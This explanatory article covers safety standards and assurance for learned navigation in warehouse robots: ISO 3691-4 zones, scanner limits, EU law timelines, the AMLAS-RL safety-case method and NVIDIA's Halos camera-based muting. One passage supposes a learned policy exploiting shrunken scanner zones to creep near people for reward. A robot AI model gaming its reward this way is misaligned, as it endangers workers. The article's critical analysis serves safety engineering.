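The main international standard is ISO 3691-4, whose second edition, *Industrial trucks* (2023), replaced the 2020 text. It covers AMRs and AGVs, but not remote-controlled vehicles, areas open to the public or severe conditions such as freezers, so a cold store needs an extra assessment. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so a buyer should check which edition a certificate refers to.

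The standard applies to the building as well as the vehicle. It divides the floor into zones:

- An operating zone is any defined area where the truck works.
- An operating hazard zone is a part of it where a person can be exposed to a hazard, such as a load transfer area or a tight gap.
- A restricted zone is an enclosed space that keeps out unauthorised people.
- A confined zone is an enclosed space that keeps out everyone.

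Aisles that pickers share with robots are normally operating zones, where the rules depend on clearance and on whether the truck's system for detecting people is active. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* reproduces part of the first edition's rules for a truck with more than 500 mm of free space on both sides and ahead.

| Person detection in the direction of travel | Top speed | Zone | Floor marking or extra warnings |
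|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Rated speed | Operating zone | Not required |
| Muted (switched off for a time) | 0.3 m/s | Operating hazard zone | Required |

The 2023 edition updated the annex that holds these rules, so the figures need checking against the current text. The 500 mm clearance is roughly the gap a person needs to avoid being crushed. A robot 0.8 m wide leaves that much on both sides only if the aisle is wider than 1.8 m and the robot stays near the middle. In a 2 m aisle, a policy that lets the robot drift more than 10 cm off centre leaves less than 500 mm on one side.

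The older European standard, EN 1525, only required a truck's person-detection system to generate a signal that lets the brakes stop the truck. ISO 3691-4 requires the truck to stop before any rigid part of it, or of its load, touches a stationary person. A manufacturer therefore has to test the scanner and the brakes together. The usual test objects are two cylinders. One is 200 mm in diameter and 600 mm long and lies on the floor to represent a fallen person. The other is 70 mm in diameter and 400 mm tall and stands upright to represent a leg.

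Person detection and braking must both reach performance level d (PL d), which corresponds to between one and ten dangerous failures per ten million hours. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the function unable to work when needed. The parking brake needs only PL b. The failure rates of the components in the chain add up, so if the scanner, the logic unit and the brake control each have three dangerous failures per ten million hours, the whole stop has nine, which is just inside PL d.

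A fleet of 100 robots that together run 730,000 hours a year would have a dangerous failure of the stop function about every 16 months at the highest failure rate PL d allows. Such a failure would injure someone only if a person were in the robot's way before the fault was detected. Demonstrating the same rate for a neural network through test driving would take millions of hours. PL d covers only failures of the stop function itself. Even when the scanner works correctly, its protective zone can be too short for the robot to stop in time, or a person can be outside its scanning plane.

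The United States has two voluntary standards of its own, B56.5 for automatic guided vehicles and R15.08 for industrial mobile robots. Part 1 of R15.08, published in 2020, is for manufacturers. Part 2, published in 2023, is for the integrators who install the robots in a particular building. R15.08 also distinguishes between plain mobile robots, those with an attachment such as a conveyor, and those that carry a robot arm.

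### People outside the scanner's plane

A typical safety scanner sweeps one horizontal plane, often 15 to 20 cm above the floor. A plane at 18 cm crosses the lying test cylinder near its top, where the cylinder is 12 cm wide, while a plane at 21 cm passes over it.

At that height the scanner detects shins, but it can miss the toes in front of them, a hand reaching under the vehicle, or a worker leaning out from a shelf. The legs of a stepladder may be thinner than the 70 mm cylinder, so a scanner set to that resolution may not detect a ladder with a worker on it. The dock coordinator who died in Washington State was probably under the forks, outside the area the sensor covered.

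Loads add hazards above the scanner's detection plane. ISO defines a truck's path as the area swept by the truck and its load, and its speed as that of the fastest-moving point on either. By this definition, a robot turning on the spot at 45 degrees a second with a pole reaching 1.5 m from its centre has a speed of about 1.2 m/s. A designer can widen the scanner's zone to cover the floor under the pole, but the scanner still won't detect a shelf that the pole is about to hit.

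A camera might detect the ladder or the shelf. If the camera feeds only the navigation software, that software is the only protection against hitting them, and its quality matters as much for those collisions as it would on a robot with no certified stop.

### People who step into the zone

The requirement to stop in time applies to a stationary person. TÜV Rheinland lists people who walk towards the truck or step sideways into its path among the cases the 2020 edition does not cover. The 2012 edition of B56.5 likewise warned that brakes cannot be expected to prevent contact with a pedestrian who steps in front of the vehicle at the last moment.

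Suppose the robot from the stopping-distance example is moving at 1.5 m/s when a worker steps out from behind a rack 0.8 m ahead. The scanner reacts and the brakes work, but the robot still hits the worker at about 1.1 m/s. At 1.16 m/s or less, it would have stopped in time. The certified stop therefore protects this worker only if the robot has already slowed down before the corner, which depends on the policy unless a separate speed limit applies there.

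A robot can also create the same situation by turning. The corners of a vehicle 1.2 m long and 0.8 m wide swing 32 cm beyond its sides when it pivots, so a zone that reaches only forward does not protect a person standing beside the vehicle. TÜV Rheinland points out that the standard sets no performance level for steering, even though the tolerable speed depends on the direction of travel. A learned policy may also move the robot backwards or sideways, so the safety scanners have to cover every direction in which the policy can move it.

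### Zones that shrink with speed

A robot needs a longer zone at higher speed. The robot in the example needs 1.2 m at 1.5 m/s but only 0.23 m at 0.5 m/s. A single long zone would stop it in every narrow aisle, so designers switch between zones as the speed changes.

Switching the scanner's protective zone according to the robot's commanded speed instead of its measured speed is dangerous. Suppose a robot is moving at 1.5 m/s with a worker standing 1.2 m ahead. The policy commands 0.5 m/s, and the zone immediately shrinks to 0.23 m, but the motors slow the robot at only 0.5 m/s². When the worker enters the smaller zone, the robot is still moving at 1.1 m/s, and it hits the worker before emergency braking begins. Had the zone stayed at 1.2 m, the robot would have stopped in time.

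A sound design measures speed with safety-rated wheel sensors and shrinks the scanner's stop zone only after the robot has slowed. Even then, a slow robot is allowed to come within a quarter of a metre of someone who is about to step back. A policy trained in a simulator that includes the scanner could also learn to exploit the smaller zone. If safety stops delay the robot and moving slowly avoids them, the policy would earn more reward by creeping close to people.

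### When stopping does harm

Hard braking can throw the load. A uniform stack of boxes 0.4 m deep and 1.8 m tall tips forward when deceleration exceeds about 2.2 m/s², unless something holds it. Braking at 3 m/s² instead of 1.5 would shorten the example robot's stop from 1.2 to 0.8 m, but it would topple that stack into the aisle. Each unnecessary stop can also shift a badly wrapped load, so the Cosmos policy's frequent stops in the iw.hub trials would matter even if none had prevented a collision.

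A stationary robot may also block a fire door, or the only way out of a dead-end aisle when the alarm goes off. If its wheels or forks have pinned someone, holding still keeps them pinned. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues in *Physical AI Safety* that automation teams must define approved exit states, so that a robot responds correctly when it loses its authorisation to act. For an AMR, that might mean rolling slowly clear of the exit before it parks.

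Restarting is another hazard. The Washington forklift stopped correctly, then resumed work as soon as the coordinator pulled the plastic away. This fits ISO's definition of automatic restart, in which the truck moves off without outside input once the condition that stopped it has cleared. The 2020 rules allow automatic restart only under set conditions. Where workers often clear jams, a safer choice is to require someone to press a button to restart the truck.

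### What a well-designed stop achieves

Most of these faults have known remedies. Engineers can fit a second scanner, an overhead sensor and pressure-sensitive bumpers, adjust the scanner zones to measured speed, strap down the load, and keep robots from parking near exits. A stop built this way would cover most contact hazards, because the person at risk is usually on foot in front of a moving vehicle, with both legs in the scanner's plane.

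The iw.hub trials partly support this. The twin policy often collided in simulation but never hit a parked obstacle once a scanner could stop it. The Cosmos and NVIDIA policies still hit parked obstacles even with the scanner. Some of those obstacles were dollies, and a flat scanner beam can pass under a dolly's deck, which may explain some of the collisions.

Classical robots depend on the same stop, and their planners do not have to meet PL d either, so it is fair to object to singling out learned policies. However, an engineer can read a classical planner's speed rules and work out where it will drive fast. For a network, the designer of the stop has to assume a top speed, a set of directions and a distance from the racks, and then make sure that the policy cannot violate those assumptions. Safety-rated software outside the network can enforce a speed limit at each blind corner. Safety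 then depends on the limits and the map that stores them, and nobody has to trust the policy to avoid people.

The policy still affects how often the stop has to work, so two robots with the same certificate can have different contact rates. Suppose a site runs 5,000 missions a day and one safety stop in 100,000 comes too late or fails to detect the person. A policy that triggers one stop per mission would then cause a contact about every 20 days, while one that triggers a stop every ten missions would cause a contact about every 200 days.

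### The law in Europe

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive, and its AI Act both affect learned navigation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how the two laws fit together.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
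| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's duties start for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | The duties start for high-risk AI built into products as a safety component, and the machinery-specific AI requirements must apply by this date |

According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the January date comes from a correction to the Machinery Regulation, which first gave 14 January. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the other two deadlines and explains that the delay occurred because the necessary standards and support measures were not ready.

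The Omnibus moves machinery to a different list in the AI Act, so only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to a robot, instead of the full set of high-risk duties that would have applied before. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as relocated, since the European Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation. Until standards for those requirements exist, a manufacturer can rely on standards written for the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) concludes that the Machinery Regulation becomes the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

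A developer therefore first needs to determine whether a navigation policy is a safety component. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers health and safety. The provider decides the intended purpose, and could say that the policy is there only to move goods efficiently. Under the second test, the provider would probably argue that the certified stop catches dangerous failures, so the policy's legal status depends partly on whether the stop does so at blind corners, around ladders and when its zones shrink.

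For an AI system in a product to count as high-risk, the product must also need an assessment by an outside body. The Machinery Regulation requires this for, among other things, safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. An AMR with a frozen navigation network and a conventional safety scanner probably won't need an outside assessment, which would leave the manufacturer to assess it. A network that replaces the scanner, or decides when to switch it off, is much more likely to need one.

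### Standards for AI inside a safety function

Under ordinary functional safety standards, engineers specify what software should do and then check it against the specification. That works badly for a person detector trained on examples, because nobody can write down what every worker looks like to a camera.

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have begun to fill the gap. Their technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI by its role in a safety function. A navigation policy behind a certified stop fits the category for AI that isn't part of the safety function but can still affect it, for instance by changing how often the function has to act. The report gives guidance but sets no requirements. A more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still forthcoming when the chip company NVIDIA described its robot safety platform. NVIDIA leads the work on that specification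 and also sells products that will be judged against it.

### Building the argument stage by stage

Standards for the stop do not specify what evidence a team should gather about the policy itself. Teams usually present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given place. One claim might be that the robot never passes a certain blind corner faster than 0.4 m/s, with test logs of the speed limiter as the evidence.

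AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building safety arguments around a learned component. It was designed for networks that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL and works through the six stages with a simulated delivery vehicle.

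For scoping, Imrie and colleagues describe the vehicle and its surroundings, then set safety requirements. The vehicle must reach a goal while avoiding one obstacle and several "unsafe zones" that could damage its goods. It starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per step. Based on domain knowledge, they require the vehicle to reach the goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions. A hazard study led to a limit of 20 steps in unsafe zones. At most 10% of missions may end in a collision, because retrieving a damaged vehicle puts staff at risk. The paper's wording of the collision limit is garbled and, taken literally, would give a 10% chance of avoiding the obstacle.

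These figures are for illustration. At a site with 5,000 missions a day, the collision limit would allow 500 collisions.

Engineers translate the system's limits into requirements on the learned component. Here the network has full control of the vehicle, so its requirements are the same as the system's limits. At this stage, engineers also identify conflicts that reward designers need to know about: staying out of unsafe zones and keeping away from the obstacle both conflict with driving straight to the goal.

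A classifier learns from a fixed data set, and the AMLAS criteria for that set are relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. A reinforcement learner generates its data by driving, so Imrie and colleagues apply those four criteria to the simulator and to the way episodes start. A simulator without forklifts would fail on completeness. In place of data sets, the data stage produces a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers are not allowed to see it.

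The developers trained the policy with DDPG, using 48 range readings as input. They planned 500 episodes of at most 500 steps, or at most 250,000 steps in total, compared with 40 million in Andersson and Doherty's small arena. The policy earned reward for progress at each step, lost 0.1 points for each step inside an unsafe zone, and lost 10 points for a collision. Ignoring discounting, a collision carries the same penalty as 100 steps in an unsafe zone, which is five times the permitted stay.

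In 1,000 internal trials, the vehicle reached its destination 60.2% of the time, collided 7.56% of the time, and averaged 15.94 steps in unsafe zones. The developers judged that it met the requirements and passed it on.

The verification team ran 500 ordinary trials, then 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 m from the obstacle. It also built a simplified mathematical model from 5,000 further runs and checked it with the program PRISM.

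| Test | Arrived (at least 60%) | Steps in unsafe zones (at most 20) | Collided (at most 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' internal trials | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verifiers' ordinary trials | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Mathematical model | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

The starts near the obstacle broke two of the three limits, and Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the data stage.

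If a later version passed, the team would install it in the full system, test whole deliveries and log the steps that led up to each error. Imrie and colleagues suggest checking this log for behavior the reward didn't rule out, such as always driving in reverse, and adding a shield that replaces dangerous commands if the log shows a need for one. The example stops before this deployment stage, and the vehicle has only been run in simulation.

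### How much those results prove

Anyone who tries to reproduce the example has to correct several printed formulas first.

| Formula | As printed | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Subtracts penalties of −0.1 and −10, which adds points | An unsafe zone costs 0.1 per step and a collision costs 10 |
| Arrival check | The chance of a collision is at least 60% | The chance of arriving is at least 60% |
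| Collision check | The chance of arriving is at most 10% | The chance of a collision is at most 10% |
| Unsafe-zone check | Counts steps until a collision | Counts steps until the mission ends |

The model numbers a collision as state 2 and arrival as state 3, but the two middle checks swap these numbers. The published results make sense only if the checks are read as intended. A developer who copied the reward as printed would train a vehicle to steer towards the obstacle. A safety case has to catch such errors, because a correct proof of the wrong formula is not evidence that the vehicle is safe.

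The internal pass is also weaker evidence than it appears, because with 1,000 trials, an arrival rate of 60.2% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 57% to 63%. Showing that a rate of 60.2% exceeds 60% would take about 160,000 trials. The shortfall near the obstacle, 57.6% from 250 trials, could also be due to chance. The increase from 15.5 to 23.5 steps in unsafe zones is stronger evidence of a problem.

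The unsafe-zone limit applies to each mission, but the test results are given as an average. As in constrained training, an average can hide a minority of missions far over the limit. A team that wants to enforce the limit has to count the missions that exceed it.

Trials end on arrival, on collision or when the energy runs out, so about 32% of the internal trials ended with an empty battery. Successful missions took about 89 of the 250 available steps, which suggests that many of the vehicles that failed were stuck or lost rather than slow. None of the three requirements distinguishes between these causes.

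The mathematical model adds limited evidence to the trials. It records the vehicle's distance from the obstacle and the unsafe zones but not its heading, so a vehicle driving at the obstacle and one driving away from it at the same distance are in the same state. Its transition probabilities come from the same simulator as the trials, so their agreement was to be expected.

The method usefully kept testing separate from development. The developers had a policy that passed, and the failure came to light because other people had decided in advance to start the vehicle in an awkward place. A warehouse team could easily do the same by having someone outside the project choose the blind corners, overhanging pallets and half-blocked aisles for its tests.

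Earlier attempts at such safety cases had other gaps. Imrie and colleagues describe a 2018 proposal that gives only general principles and a 2024 safety case for a learned controller on a small self-driving test car. The 2024 case applied three of the AMLAS stages to a finished component, when it was too late for the safety requirements to shape the training.

A safety case for an AMR would also need to record the top speed, directions of travel and clearances that the designers of the certified stop assumed, and give evidence that something outside the policy network enforces them. It would list the changes that require a review, such as a retrained network, a taller load or a moved rack, because the safety case would otherwise no longer describe the current robot or building.

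### NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics

AMLAS-RL prescribes a process and leaves the choice of equipment to the developer. Halos for Robotics, which NVIDIA (2026) launched in June, mainly supplies equipment, combining a computer module and safety software with an inspection service. The module has a separate section for safety functions, with its own power and clocks, so a crash in the AI software should not stop the safety software. Parts of the platform were in early access at launch. The first customer is Agility, whose humanoid robot Digit works in warehouses and factories.

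Separating the hardware in this way helps with random faults but doesn't make a neural network more accurate. A detector that misclassifies a crouching worker as a box will make the same error on certified hardware.

The part most relevant to warehouses is a design NVIDIA calls outside-in safety. Cameras on the building's walls and ceiling track people and vehicles, and the software can slow a robot, stop it or temporarily mute its onboard safety system. NVIDIA's example is a driverless forklift loading a trailer. Inside the trailer, the forklift's sensors mistake cargo and walls for obstacles, so it crawls or stops. When the forklift is inside and the cameras find nobody in the loading area, the software mutes the onboard system so the forklift can work at full efficiency. When a worker enters the area, the software switches the system back on.

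Letting AI decide when the certified stop is active reverses the common argument for learned navigation, in which the stop protects people from the AI's mistakes. In the 2020 table for roomy aisles, muting the stop lowers the speed limit to 0.3 m/s. Full efficiency therefore needs a different justification, presumably that nobody can be in the trailer, much as in a confined zone. The cameras then have to ensure this in place of a fence.

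Unlike a fence, a detector can miss people. If workers enter the loading area 50 times a day and the cameras miss one entry in 10,000, a worker would be near an unprotected forklift about once every 200 days. Even when the cameras detect a worker, a forklift moving at 1.5 m/s travels 75 cm if the software takes half a second to register the worker and restore the scanner.

NVIDIA addresses some of this with a separate monitor that looks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data, such as those of a dock where a light has failed. The monitor restores the onboard system when it finds any of these. The software also combines several camera views before it acts, and discards events that arrive late. This is safe for a late "area clear" message, but for a late "worker entered" message it is safe only if the software also switches the scanner back on when information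 is missing. An assessor should test that case.

TÜV Rheinland has inspected the trailer example as a safety concept, a step that comes before certifying a working dock. NVIDIA's inspection lab, accredited by the US body ANAB, checks how customers build Halos into their products. The customer then takes the lab's certificate to an independent body such as TÜV Rheinland for final certification. This saves repeated work, but the company that sold the parts does the first inspection.

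Halos has no test of a navigation policy comparable to the AMLAS-RL runs that start near the obstacle. Halos hardware could enforce the speed limits that a learned policy needs, and its cameras could warn a robot about a worker behind a rack, whom no onboard sensor can detect. A site that used the cameras only to slow or stop robots, and never to mute a scanner, would get that warning without losing any existing protection.
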